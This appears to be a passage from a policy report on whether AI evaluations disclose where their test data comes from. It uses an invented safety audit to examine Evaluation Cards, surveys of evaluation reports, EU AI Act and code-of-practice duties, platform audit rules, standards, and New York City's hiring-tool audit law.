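The thin coverage reflects the literature, which calls for more disclosure in general but seldom focuses on where test data comes from. Of the 730 recommendations that Reuel and colleagues extracted, 146 (20%) concerned test data or prompts in some way, but only 24 (3%) had the choice and construction of test data as their main theme, while 320 (44%) concerned reporting and transparency.

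### What "provenance" means on an evaluation card

The Evaluation Cards website shows a signal called "provenance" alongside the results, together with reproducibility, completeness and comparability. A reader could easily take "provenance" to mean the history of the test data.

The signal mainly records who reported the score. Each result is labelled "first party" if the model's developer produced it, "third party" if an independent organisation did, and "collaborative" if they worked together. The signal also shows whether anyone else has reported the same score, and lists risks related to the benchmark. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* puts the question as "Who ran the evaluation, and what real-world risk does it speak to?" Reuel and colleagues had good reason to include this, because every policy specialist they interviewed raised it. But these labels can mislead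 readers about the data.

In the invented audit, an outside auditor ran the test, so the result would be labelled "third party". But the auditee had collected all 2,000 candidates, filtered them and handed over the remaining 500. The label would be correct, but it would make the 96% look more independent than it was. The reporting organisation also supplies the label itself, which Reuel and colleagues list as one of the signal's limitations.

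BenchmarkCards uses "provenance" to mean the document each statement on the card came from, while Bordes and colleagues use it to mean a test's release date and the organisation and authors behind it. Naming the testing company could therefore satisfy a law or contract that required only "provenance information". A law or contract meant to reveal where the test items came from and how they were generated, filtered and altered would have to require those details explicitly.

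### A sample record

This information takes little space. The record below describes the invented audit and adds some invented details. For each item, the last column names a form that already includes a question about it.

| Entry | Answer | Form with a matching question |
|---|---|---|
| Who made and who ran the test | The auditee supplied all the requests. An outside auditor ran them. | Evaluation Cards checklist |
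| Candidates | 2,000: a language model wrote 1,050, 350 came from a public benchmark, and 600 came from real users. | Datasheet |
| Generation | One model wrote its 1,050 requests in March from a template for openly harmful requests. The auditor holds the exact prompt. | Evaluation Cards checklist |
| Filtering | The auditee removed duplicates and requests that its staff marked "unclear": 700 model-written, 210 from the benchmark, 590 from users. | Datasheet |
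| Rejected items | The auditee kept them. The auditor did not inspect them. | Datasheet |
| Reference verdicts | Two of the auditor's staff judged every answer. | Eval Factsheet |
| Contamination | The benchmark has been public for five years. The developer has not stated whether it trained on it. | Evaluation Cards checklist |
| Safe answers by source | 340 of 350 model-written, 134 of 140 from the benchmark, 6 of 10 from users. | Evaluation Cards checklist |

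The filtering entry is the most revealing, because it shows that the filter kept 33% of the model-written requests and 40% of those from the benchmark, but fewer than 2% of the real ones. Real messages are often unclear, so this does not prove bad faith. A reader would still want the auditor to test a sample of the 590, and would know from the record that they exist.

The record includes none of the requests or user messages. It does disclose that nobody inspected the rejects and that the developer said nothing about training. An auditee free to choose what to report would probably omit both weaknesses.

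On the public website, by comparison, a sentence such as "synthetic, public and user-submitted prompts, filtered for quality" would be enough to fill the source box, and any filled box earns full credit, however little information it contains.

### How complete the public record is

Reuel and colleagues use the website to measure reporting. On 4 June 2026 it held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from leaderboards, testing tools and direct contributions. English-language benchmarks and the largest models are over-represented. People arguing for compulsory disclosure are likely to quote three of the findings.

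Reuel and colleagues grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing from 96.5% of them. Most tests have only two such settings, temperature and the token limit. Temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, was missing from 93.9% of combinations, and the token limit, which caps the length of an answer, was missing from 95.6%. Tests of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, also need details such as a plan and limits for the run, but no agent test had either.

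Temperature and token limits don't show where the questions came from. An evaluator could publish a complete history of every item and still be counted in the 96.5% for omitting a setting, or could report both settings, disclose nothing about the items and be left out of it. The figure is evidence about evaluators' general reporting habits, and only indirectly about whether they disclose the source of their data.

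For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the collection held results from both developers and outsiders. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them on average. Part of the gap may come from how the website gathers results. Some arrive directly from testing tools in a structured format with fields for these settings, while a developer's settings may be in a long PDF that nobody has converted. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the results they collected probably differ from those they didn't collect.

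**Thin documentation.** The completeness score is the average over the 28 fields,

*C*(*b*) = (1/28) × Σ *s*(*f*, *b*),

where *s*(*f*, *b*) is 1 if field *f* has an entry for benchmark *b*, 0 if it is blank, and a fraction if the field has several parts and only some have entries. The median over the 635 benchmarks was 10.7%, the equivalent of three fields out of 28.

This figure is much less damning than it looks, because most of the fields draw on a benchmark card and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks for GPT-5, the 64 with a card had 93% of the fields filled in (26 of 28), while the rest had 11% (about three). The other two fields, a link to a plan registered in advance and whether the benchmark is still in use, were blank for every benchmark in the collection, so benchmarks with a card tend to score about as high as any benchmark could.

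Two-thirds of the benchmarks had no card, so the median fell among those. If the GPT-5 pattern holds for the whole collection, the mean would be about 38%. Generating 107 more cards of the same quality would give just over half of the benchmarks a card and raise the median from 11% to about 93%, even though no benchmark's makers would have disclosed anything new.

A benchmark can have a long paper about its construction and still look almost undocumented on the website because nobody has made a card from the paper. In its guide for policymakers, the EvalEval Coalition tells them that a blank means "not reported" and that they should treat it as a claim the reporter chose not to make. That is fair when a developer's own results page omits the temperature, but unfair to the makers of a benchmark that has no card. The guide also treats completeness as whether anyone tested the relevant risks,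 which is different from the share of fields filled in.

The score can also be too generous. The software that fills in the cards checks that statements are accurate, but not that they include what matters most. Data origin also has little effect on the score, since leaving the source box blank lowers it by at most 1/28, or 3.6 percentage points, even if the box counts as a whole field. A benchmark could therefore score well even if its card had no information about how its makers chose the questions. Reuel and colleagues themselves warn that developers may present high completeness as a sign of a good test.

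Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had a result from only one party, so readers can seldom compare one account of a test with another. That party was usually not the developer. Results from developers alone were most common for agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

Organisations that test the same model on the same metric often report different scores. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had scored a model on the same metric, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. Scores for QwQ-32B, an open model, range from 12.0% to 76.4% on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning. The organisations were all nominally using the same questions, so the history of the questions is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Differences in prompts, settings or scoring are more likely causes.

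The collection is also limited to public benchmark results. Even with better extraction, it would never include an auditee's private set of 500 requests, which is where provenance matters most.

### What evaluation reports leave out

Staufer and colleagues studied documents closer to audits, 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from October 2023 to February 2025. Some were developers' model cards and technical papers, and others came from outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI safety institute. They scored each report on nine elements of the audit card, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

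| Element | Average score, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Justification of choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity of the process | 0.15 |

Of these scores, the 1.15 for procedure is the most closely related to the test data. Three reports gave a comprehensive account of procedure and the other 17 gave a minimal one. On access, seven reports gave minimal information and 13 gave none. On integrity, which covers conflicts of interest and how the evaluators were chosen and paid, only three reports gave any information, and they mostly described the terms for people who took the test as a human comparison group rather than for the evaluators.

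Reports tend to describe the test and leave out the circumstances that might have influenced it. Data filtering is partly a feature of the test and partly one of those circumstances. It is a technical step, which favours disclosure, but describing it can also reveal that the auditee shaped the result.

Staufer and colleagues chose the reports for their survey rather than drawing them at random, and they acknowledge that a three-point scale loses detail. The scores measure how thorough the reporting was, not how good the test was, so a report could score 2 for review if it stated that it had no review and justified this. All the reports are now at least 21 months old. The audit card has no entry for data origin, so nobody scored the reports on it.

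Disclosure varied even within one company, which bears on whether voluntary disclosure is dependable. Google DeepMind published four of the 20 documents, and their averages were 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44. The company plainly knew how to write a fuller report but did so for only some of the documents. Model cards are shorter than technical papers, which explains some of the variation, but the two lowest scores belong to a paper and a card about the same model.

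Neither survey counts how often evaluators disclose where their test items came from. But more than nine in ten of the public results leave out the temperature setting, a single number that reveals no trade secret and embarrasses nobody. An auditee that had removed 590 real requests would have the usual reasons for leaving things out, such as lack of time, and a strong extra reason to say nothing. It would be surprising if auditees disclosed their filtering more readily than evaluators disclose their settings.

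The inference is much weaker for academic benchmarks, whose makers write papers about how they built them and want others to trust and use them. In the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier, Bean and colleagues could work out what kinds of source the items came from, so the papers must often contain at least that much. Voluntary disclosure probably works tolerably well for people who gain from it, but readers most need the record for auditees with something to hide, who have less reason to disclose.

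Better forms are unlikely to change this on their own. Gebru and colleagues reported early on that academics had published datasheets and that Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying them out internally. They expected most creators to complete a datasheet only if it fitted into their existing work, but they opposed automatic completion because it would defeat the purpose of making creators think. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms filled in by hand have never caught on widely, so they use software to extract what they can from published documents. Both objections have merit. But neither method will reveal a fact like the number of rejected requests in a private test set unless the auditee wants to give it, because people can leave a form blank and software can only extract what somebody chose to publish.

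### What governance frameworks asked for

Staufer and colleagues also checked whether 21 governance frameworks called for evaluators to report these elements. The frameworks were six laws, bills or other government instruments, nine sets of norms such as NIST's risk management framework, and the safety policies of six AI companies. A framework scored 1 on an element if it required or recommended reporting it, and 0 otherwise. For company policies, they scored whether the company disclosed the element.

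Thirteen of the 21 covered how evaluators carried out the test, eight covered the integrity of the process, and two covered access and resources. All six company policies covered procedure, but of the six government instruments, only the EU's AI Act, taken together with its accompanying draft code of practice, did.

These scores are generous. The EU received a 1 on all nine elements, although Staufer and colleagues note in an appendix that the draft code did not require developers to include conflicts of interest in the report itself. A framework could also receive a 1 for procedure without covering where the test items came from. The survey reflects early 2025, when the US entry was an executive order that the government had already repealed, Brazil's was a bill, and the EU's code was in its third draft.

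## What laws and audit standards require

Those scores apply to the rules as they stood in early 2025. The EU has since begun to apply its law to general-purpose AI models, finished its code of practice and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. In the United States, NIST has drafted guidance on testing, and several companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors.

EU law requires organisations to keep records about their test data and lets authorities see many of them, but the public sees almost none. The main exception is the law on audits of large online platforms.

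### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and biometric identification. An AI safety component can also be high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that is covered by the laws listed in Annex I and already needs outside assessment. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has to meet the requirements, so it is normally the auditee.

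In its current wording, the European Commission's *Article 10* covers training data, validation data (which developers use to tune a system) and testing data. Providers need suitable practices for "data collection processes and the origin of data", and for steps such as labelling, cleaning and enrichment. They also have to examine the data for biases and identify gaps. For systems built without training a model, such as a set of hand-written rules, these requirements apply only to the testing data.

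Article 10 also requires testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and to reflect the setting in which people will use the system. If the assistant in the invented audit were a high-risk system, its provider would struggle to defend a test in which real users supplied 10 of 500 requests. The article has no specific rule on contamination or on test items written by a language model, although "origin" would naturally include whether a model wrote them.

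The provider's written record goes into the technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum that documentation must contain. Providers must describe the training data's "provenance, scope and main characteristics" and how they obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it. For testing data, they have to describe only the "main characteristics". They must also include the test procedures, the metrics, the test logs and all test reports, and the people responsible must date and sign the reports.

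It is unclear whether a provider has to document where its test data came from. Annex IV mentions provenance for training data but omits it for testing data a few lines later, so on a narrow reading the provider does not have to. But Annex IV is only a minimum, and under Article 11 the documentation has to demonstrate that the system meets all the requirements, including Article 10. A provider can hardly demonstrate good practice on the origin of its test data without writing down the origin, so on a broader reading it has to document it.

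The wider reading fits the text better, but a provider that treated Annex IV as a checklist could enter "500 English-language requests, partly synthetic" and consider that enough. Smaller companies may write even less. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets them use a simplified form that the Commission must draw up and outside assessors must accept.

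The outside assessors are notified bodies, organisations that national governments have approved to check products against EU law. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives them "full access to the training, validation, and testing data sets used", where relevant and as far as their task requires. They can demand more evidence or further tests, and they must run adequate tests themselves if the provider's tests do not satisfy them. They can get access to the trained model only after all other reasonable means have failed.

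The word "used" might not cover the 1,500 requests that the auditee in the invented audit rejected. An assessor could still ask for them as further evidence, but would have no particular reason to do so without knowing about them. A record of the filtering therefore matters even to an assessor with full access to the test set.

This arrangement resembles the limited disclosure that the Canadian institute favours, but it covers fewer systems than it appears to. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers assess their own compliance for every use in Annex III except biometrics. Accordingly, the EU's list of system types that notified bodies can apply to assess includes only biometric systems from Annex III. A company therefore doesn't need any outsider to look at its test data before it sells hiring software. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and the data sets,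 but they see them only if they decide to request them.

For regulated products, an outside assessment is more likely, and the same rights of access to data apply. In its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, expects assessors to need manufacturers' data sets and, if necessary, independent and well-documented data for additional tests. Tests on independent data would be a small version of controlled testing. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment, but only if it has followed official standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

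Customers have a weaker claim, because Article 13 requires providers to include relevant information about their data sets, including testing data, in the instructions for use only "when appropriate". These provisions give the public no right to the test data or its history.

None of these duties binds anyone yet. The July amendment moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare.

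Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company could put a hiring tool on the market in November 2027, make no significant changes to its design, and never have to document its test data under these rules. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

### General-purpose models

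The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are more explicit about test data than its rules for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, an unofficial copy of the text, developers must document the data they used for training, testing and validation. This documentation must include the "type and provenance of data and curation methodologies", such as filtering, as well as the number of data points and how the developer obtained and selected them.

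Full answers would cover most of a provenance record. They would also put the histories of the training and test data in one document, which would help anyone looking for overlap between them.

Several qualifications weaken the duty. Developers provide the information only "where applicable" and as appropriate to the model's size and risk. A developer that wanted to disclose less could also argue that "testing" data means only the part of its own dataset that it held back from training, and not the benchmarks and safety tests it ran later. That argument isn't very convincing, since a benchmark is data used for testing in the ordinary sense. The annex covers evaluations in a separate section, which applies to models with "systemic risk" (broadly the most capable ones). That section requires developers to describe their evaluation strategies, criteria, metrics and results, but not where the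 test items came from.

Compliance forms could also obscure the difference between training data and test data. A questionnaire from Dastra, which makes compliance software, has a single section on data for "training, testing, and validation", with one question on provenance and one on how the developer obtained and selected the data. A developer could answer both by describing web crawling and never mention its test sets.

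Developers do not have to publish this documentation. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that they provide it to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, or to national authorities when asked. Some open-source models are exempt. The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the code of practice adds that authorities must keep what they receive confidential and protect trade secrets.

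Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but not of the data they use to test their models. This duty began on 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025).

Unlike the high-risk rules, the rules for general-purpose models already apply. The Commission has been able to fine developers under them since 2 August 2026.

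### The code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and prove it in some other way.

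The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory sends the AI Office a "model report" by the time the model goes on the market, although the office can allow a short delay. The report includes all results relevant to the model's systemic risks. This forbids cherry-picking, although the developer decides which results are relevant. For each evaluation, the developer describes the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it tried to draw out the model's full abilities. It also compares scores across model versions and settings.

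Signatories may redact the report only where national security law requires it. They therefore cannot cite trade secrecy, one of the main arguments for limited disclosure, to withhold parts of the report from the AI Office.

The developer also supplies "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant evaluation. These samples let an official see what the questions look like and whether the scoring makes sense. Five is too few to reveal much about the make-up of a test. If the 500 requests in the invented audit came under the code, the chance that five random samples would include at least one of the ten real requests is

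1 − C(490, 5)/C(500, 5) ≈ 0.096,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. An official would most likely see only model-written and benchmark requests. The chance of seeing any of the 20 unsafe answers is about 19%.

The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples. It would need 129 of the 500 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one real request. Even with all 500, it would learn nothing about the 1,500 rejected candidates.

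Appendix 3 of the code sets the standard for the evaluations themselves, and each of its three criteria has a definition in the glossary.

- **Internal validity** means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test and free of flaws in method. A developer might show this by using large samples, keeping test data out of training, reporting how often human graders agreed, or disclosing how it created and managed a new evaluation.
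- **External validity** means that the results are a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer might document the test environment, how it differs from real use and how varied it is.
- **Reproducibility** means that others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A developer might securely give the AI Office enough of the evaluation data and code to repeat the work.

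Together, these methods cover contamination and the deployment gap better than any form in the previous section that people actually fill in. But they are only examples. Signatories must ensure that an evaluation is valid, and they can choose how to demonstrate it. A developer that disclosed how it wrote its questions could plausibly claim to have followed the code, but so could one that relied on large samples and repeated runs and didn't say where its questions came from.

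The code also requires independent external evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Those evaluators get the relevant training data, test sets and past results, as far as the risk and the method require. Developers promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without permission. Keeping that promise protects the evaluators' test items from ending up in training data.

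Signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. But they publish a summary of the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary gives high-level results and can omit sensitive commercial information.

### Audits of large online platforms

The strongest binding precedent for a public record comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which already applies, sets out how auditors do the work.

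Auditors need relevant and reliable evidence, and their samples must represent the data they come from. In the regulation's report template, auditors describe their procedures and justify their sample sizes and sampling methods. They also list the information they relied on as evidence, with its type and source, when they collected it and what period it covers. The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information from the public version.

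An auditor who tested a recommendation algorithm on 500 cases would therefore have to state in a public document how many cases there were and where they came from. This requirement weakens the argument that publishing such facts is impractical.

The template was designed for every kind of audit evidence, including interviews and policy documents, so it has no separate entries for filtering or for items that a language model wrote. "Supplied by the audited provider" could count as a source. The audits check compliance with the Digital Services Act, which covers matters such as illegal content and risks to users. They do not check the general performance of an AI system.

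The European Union's July 2026 amendment gives these audits a larger role in AI. If an AI system is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine, the platform's risk assessments and audits are the "first point of entry" for assessing it. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards. A chatbot built into a major search engine might therefore have its test evidence described publicly under the platform rules, but a stand-alone hiring tool covered by the high-risk rules would not.

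### Technical standards

Official European standards are supposed to turn the AI Act's general terms into procedures. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, a 2025 presentation by Davenport, covers the standards work on data. Davenport convenes a working group of the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A standard could settle whether "main characteristics" includes the origin of test items. Without one, providers have to judge for themselves how much to write. The late arrival of standards was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

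ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for how organisations manage AI, has a control on data provenance. An organisation that adopts the control defines and documents a process for recording where the data in its AI systems came from. Organisations can leave out a control if they justify the omission. Certifiers check that the management system works, and a customer cannot learn from the certificate where any particular test set came from.

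The most specific advice on records comes from the ten-member international network whose rule on separate tuning data came up earlier. Its members include the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic scoring. It advises them to

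- document what each benchmark claims to measure, and judge the claim by how its makers built and validated it
- inspect test items by hand where possible, and consider the risk of contamination
- record how they divided the items between tuning and final testing, and why
- record every change to the prompts or settings, including versions they discarded
- keep full logs of the model's answers and of any automatic judge, labelled as trial runs or final runs.

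The last two records would be particularly useful against cherry-picking, because a reader could see how many runs came before the reported one. But the network advises evaluators to keep them, not to publish them.

As a starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result. An auditor who split the 500 requests this way at random would report on 100 to 150 of them, including perhaps two or three from real users. A provenance record for all 500 would describe a different set from the one scored, so the record has to show which items the auditor used for the final result.

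The guidance doesn't cover building new evaluations, so it explains how to document the choice and use of a public benchmark, but not how an auditee should document requests that it generated and filtered itself. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also leaves open which practices an evaluator with few resources should prioritize.

The network drew heavily on NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance from the United States. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. It is for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators, and NIST hopes it will also help buyers who read evaluation reports. The network's later guidance still links to the initial draft. NIST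 describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary.

A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers how to design an assessment. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation starts from its own objectives and works through four stages to build a set of "events", in which it tests a system and collects data on the concepts it wants to measure. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026. The framework could help an auditor choose a test closer to real use, but it gives a customer or regulator no right to know which test the auditor chose.

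### The White House Accord

New York City has a binding law on audits of hiring software, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the federal initiative on outside audits, is voluntary. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026), an article by Smith, Link and colleagues at the audit firm EY, treats the agreement as a matter of board oversight, which suggests more emphasis on governance than on test evidence.

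Boards rely heavily on internal controls, a company's own procedures for preventing or catching errors, such as requiring a second person to approve a payment. An auditor can check that controls exist and that staff follow them without reading any test items. A promise to hire an auditor therefore doesn't guarantee that the auditor will examine evaluation data. That depends on what each auditor's contract requires.

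Controls could still cover test data. For example, a company could require staff who remove an item from a test set to log the item, the reason and their name. An auditor could check that log with fairly little effort. In the invented audit, the auditor would have seen from the log that staff removed 590 of 600 real requests.

The table shows what each instrument requires as of 5 December 2026. "Authority" means a public body or a government-approved assessor.

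| Instrument | Keep a record about test data | Show it to an authority | Publish it | Binding now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes: main characteristics, test logs and signed reports; arguably origin too | Yes: national authorities, and a notified body where one is involved | No | No: from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes: provenance, filtering and selection, where applicable | Yes, on request | No: the public summary covers only training data | Yes, but older models have until August 2027 |
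| Code of practice, models with systemic risk | Yes: a detailed description of evaluations, for ten years | Yes: a model report with at least five random samples per evaluation | Only a high-level summary, where necessary | Voluntary |
| Regulation 2024/436, large platforms | Yes: type, source and dates of audit evidence | Yes | Yes, except confidential information | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A process for recording data provenance | No | No | Voluntary |
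| International network's guidance | Advised: data splits, changes and full logs | No | No | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-2 and AI 200-2 | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | Voluntary drafts |
| White House Accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | Voluntary |

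## What happened when New York required it

New York City already makes employers publish where their audit data came from. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The regulations that implement the law, set out in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, require the summary to include the "source and explanation of the data".

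The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Unlike most of the EU's duties, the law is in force and its results are public, so researchers have been able to study whether employers obey it and whether the explanations help anyone.

### What employers have to publish

The audit compares how a tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, they replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

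US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies once it publishes the figure and can keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Auditors normally have to use "historical data", meaning records from real use of the tool. Several employers that use the same tool can pool their records, but an employer can rely on the pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. "Test data" means any other data, such as invented applicants, and employers can rely on it only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), lets the auditor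 decide whether there is too little and sets no requirements for the test data itself, but forbids auditors to guess applicants' race or sex.

| Situation | What the summary should contain |
|---|---|
| Every audit | The source and explanation of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown |
| Historical data from only some regions or periods | The reason for the limit |
| Test data | Why the auditor did not use historical data, and how somebody generated and obtained the test data |
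| A group under 2% of the data, left out of the impact ratios | The auditor's justification, the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate |

The city does not specify how detailed an explanation has to be, so an employer could plausibly comply with a single sentence.

### The city's sample audit

The regulations include a hypothetical audit as an example. In it, a vendor collects records from several employers and gives them to the auditor, who calculates the ratios. The ratios for four of the seven racial and ethnic groups are enough to show the pattern.

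| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 43.9% | 0.85 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

A note adds that the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race, whom the auditor left out. Every group in the table passes the four-fifths rule, but those 250 people could change that. Suppose *x* of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the rate for White applicants stayed the same. The ratio for Black applicants would then be

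(170/(390 + *x*)) / (412/797),

which falls below 0.8 when *x* reaches 22. Fewer than one in ten of the unknown applicants could therefore turn a pass into a breach.

That would take an unusual pattern, though. If Black applicants made up the same share of the 250 as of everyone else, there would be about 38 of them. The tool would need to have selected at most six (16%), compared with 44% of the applicants known to be Black. People who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it, but probably not often by that much. Readers can't settle this from the summary, because employers must publish how many people were in the unknown category but not how many of them the tool selected.

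The 2% exclusion is less of a problem than it looks. The only ratio below 0.8 in the sample is 0.79, for Native American or Alaska Native women, a group small enough that the auditor could have left the ratio out. But that ratio is weak evidence, because the tool selected 7 of the 17 applicants in the group, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Even if the auditor had left it out, the employer would still have had to publish the number of applicants and their selection rate, so a reader could have worked out the ratio.

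Publishing counts also lets readers catch mistakes, and the sample contains one. The table by race shows that the tool selected 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, but the table that also splits them by sex shows 172 of 395. The 13 extra applicants in the first table cannot account for its 32 extra selections. Using the second table's figures, the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.84, not 0.97.

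The description of the data is much less useful than the counts. An employer that copied it would tell readers that the records came through the vendor from real applicants to several employers, but not which employers, how many records each supplied, what jobs the applicants wanted, or whether the vendor had left anyone out.

### How many employers published an audit

In September 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported finding public audit results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

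The largest search of employers came soon afterwards, when 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and recorded what the search was like for a job applicant (*Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The investigators found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the audits.

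Nobody knows how many of the 391 had to publish, so 18 out of 391, or 4.6%, is not a compliance rate. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A tool whose score gets 40% of the weight is not covered if an interview gets 45%, but it is covered if two other factors get 30% each. Employers make this judgement themselves, and applicants cannot see the weights. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or decided that its tool was exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

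The industry was partly responsible for the narrow scope. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) read the 46 comments the city received in the last round of consultation and found that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups had warned that the "substantially assist" test would let employers declare themselves exempt.

The number of published audit reports rose later but stayed small. By early November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, including some vendors with no duty to publish. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry survey had found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies used applicant-tracking software, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

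### What the published audits revealed

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding these reports and extracting their contents. The 44 reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. In the remaining four reports (9%), the researchers could not tell which kind the auditor had used, even though the summary must include the data's source.

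Some of the test data had little to do with the tools. In a 2024 audit from Landed and Conductor AI, a Python random-number function generated the scores of invented applicants. Ratios calculated from random scores don't measure the tool, and they almost always look good. With 1,000 invented men and 1,000 invented women, about 500 of each would score above the median. To breach the four-fifths rule, the split would have to be at least as uneven as 444 to 556. The standard deviation of each count is about 11, so the chance of that is below one in a million.

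In another case, BABL AI's 2024 audit of HackerRank's image analysis tool, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. A fair tool could produce equal rates, but an auditor would also get them from data with no differences for the tool to react to. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that either kind of result has any relation to how the tools affect real applicants.

Historical data brought a different problem, because readers could not always tell which employers it came from. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted audits of HireVue's tools by DCI Consulting Group, and some of the results were identical across employers. One set of figures by gender in Pfizer's 2023 audit matched a set in Burlington's audit for interns and new graduates. Gerchick and colleagues could not establish why. The likeliest reason is that the audits used pooled data from several employers,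 which is legal. But someone applying to Pfizer would want to know how Pfizer's own applicants had fared, and could not tell how many of them were in the data.

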